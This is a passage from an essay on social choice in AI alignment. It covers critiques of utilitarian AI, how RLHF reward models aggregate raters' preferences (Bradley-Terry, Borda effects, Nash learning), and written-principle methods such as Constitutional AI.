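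Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that maximising everyone's preferences would be computationally intractable, as critics of central planning have said of planning whole economies. This objection is weaker, because a utilitarian AI could leave most decisions to markets if markets make them better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard by which we judge its results. Their political objection is harder to answer. They argue that no company or state with a realistic chance of building such an AI has an incentive to make it impartial, and that whoever did build it would hold immense power. They think the more likely result is a "tyranny of creator values".

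Their alternative is many AI systems, each following standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should serve its user without harming other people. Those affected would negotiate the standards, ideally settling on ones that nobody could reasonably reject. This is much easier for the designers, because people can agree on a rule without agreeing on how to compare their gains. Ann and Bob might both accept a town vote on the plot, although they will never agree on how much the library is worth to each of them.

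The proposal is more convincing for assistants and cars than for an AI that governs. We already have a fairly clear idea of what a good assistant does, but there is no established role of ruling everyone, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we should not build an AI to fill it. Their standards may also fail to settle a conflict. Where people have not agreed on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an AI could follow the norms they would agree to. To work out what Ann and Bob would agree to, the AI has to assume a starting point for the bargain and decide which objections are reasonable. As with the judgements behind idealised preferences, different choices here could lead to a different building.

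### One reward for many raters

AI systems already combine many people's judgements, although usually not by Harsanyi's rule. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer uses the pooled choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what voting theory implies about this method.

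Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, *r*:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The fit selects the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and their utilities are on a common scale.

| Raters | Choice | Gain to each from the preferred answer | Total gain |
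|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Always A | 1 | 60 |
| 40 | Always B | 3 | 120 |

A wins 60% of the comparisons, so its fitted reward is higher than B's by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The sum of utilities, however, favours B by 120 to 60. If the 60 raters gained 3 each and the 40 gained 1 each, the sum would favour A by 180 to 40. The recorded choices would be the same in both cases, so no method could distinguish the two populations using this data alone.

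Later training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. The standard formula multiplies the ratio of A to B in the model's answers by e raised to the power of the reward difference times the training strength. If a model starts out giving A and B equally often, a strength of 10 makes it give A about 98% of the time, so the 40 raters who preferred B almost never see B.

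Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and how often they choose an answer gives some information about how much they care. If each rater individually follows the Bradley–Terry model, someone who gains 1 from A chooses it about 73% of the time. But once the gain is large, the choice is almost certain, and a larger gain barely changes it. Suppose 80 raters gain 1 each from A and 20 gain 10 each from B. The 20 choose B practically every time, as they would if they gained 100. A still wins about 58% of all comparisons, although the sum favours B by 200 to 80. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled choices reliably identify the answer with the higher total only if the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the gain.

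Using hesitation to measure the strength of a preference also assumes, without argument, a common scale for comparing raters' gains. A rater who chooses firmly appears to gain more than one who hesitates, even if they differ only in decisiveness.

When there are more than two answers, an ideal Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by *Borda score*, the probability that a rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are present. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, and we add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A also beats the paraphrase 60% of the time, so its score is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats its paraphrase, so its score is 70% and it gets the highest reward. Variance normalisation had the same weakness when a civil servant split one policy into two. Halpern and colleagues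 describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but a designer who uses it must decide how to measure the distance between answers.

The method can even violate unanimity. An ideal fit gives each answer its own reward and always ranks an answer that everyone prefers above its rival, but a real reward model uses one set of parameters for all answers. In an extreme case, a model that could detect only length might learn from most comparisons that longer answers are better, and then score a rambling answer above a short one that every rater preferred. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such failures can occur in reward models that add up weighted features and in richer ones. A system trained this way may therefore fail to satisfy the Pareto premise, let alone maximise a sum.

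Other rules reduce this loss of utility. *Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the single reward with a search for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and η measures how reliably raters choose the answer they like more. When η is large, the pooled reward can select an answer whose total utility is lower than the best available by a factor of about η or more. With Nash learning, the factor is about η/2 in the worst case, and no rule does better if each rater makes only one comparison. But Nash learning would not help the 40 raters in the first example, because A beats B by a majority and would therefore always be chosen.

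A developer can also collect more information from raters. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under some assumptions about the form of people's utilities, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater in the population. The developer can then maximise the sum of utilities or a more egalitarian measure. The time a rater takes to decide may also be evidence of how strongly they feel.

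Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose estimating each person's utilities separately and then combining them in a weighted sum, citing Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for using one. They assume that each person's utility is itself a weighted sum of features of an answer, so maximising the social total becomes a standard optimisation problem. The designer must supply the weights for the social total and can add limits on how much any person or group may lose.

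People who know that the strength of their preferences counts have a reason to exaggerate it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a separate vote on each decision removes this incentive, because a vote records only which option a person prefers. But a utilitarian also needs to know how strong each preference is. In the first example, A would win such a vote by 60 to 40.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to treating the raters' choices as utilities. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and a rater can judge that without benefiting from either answer. If the raters are all estimating the same thing, going with the majority is a sensible way to reduce mistakes. When they disagree about what "harmless" means, a developer who pools their choices is choosing between their values, perhaps without noticing.

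### Written principles

Developers also train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles, and the developer then trains it on the revisions. Edelman and colleagues group this method with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. They call both *values-as-text*, because the principles are written in ordinary language, without any theory of what a value is or how values fit together. They argue that vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

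Written principles do not avoid the problem of aggregation. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views about which principles to include, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. A text that includes both honesty and kindness without ranking them has a gap like Ann's, but a model that has to answer a question will favour one. Edelman and colleagues want a more structured description of values that records why people hold each one and how it supports their others, but they concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical.
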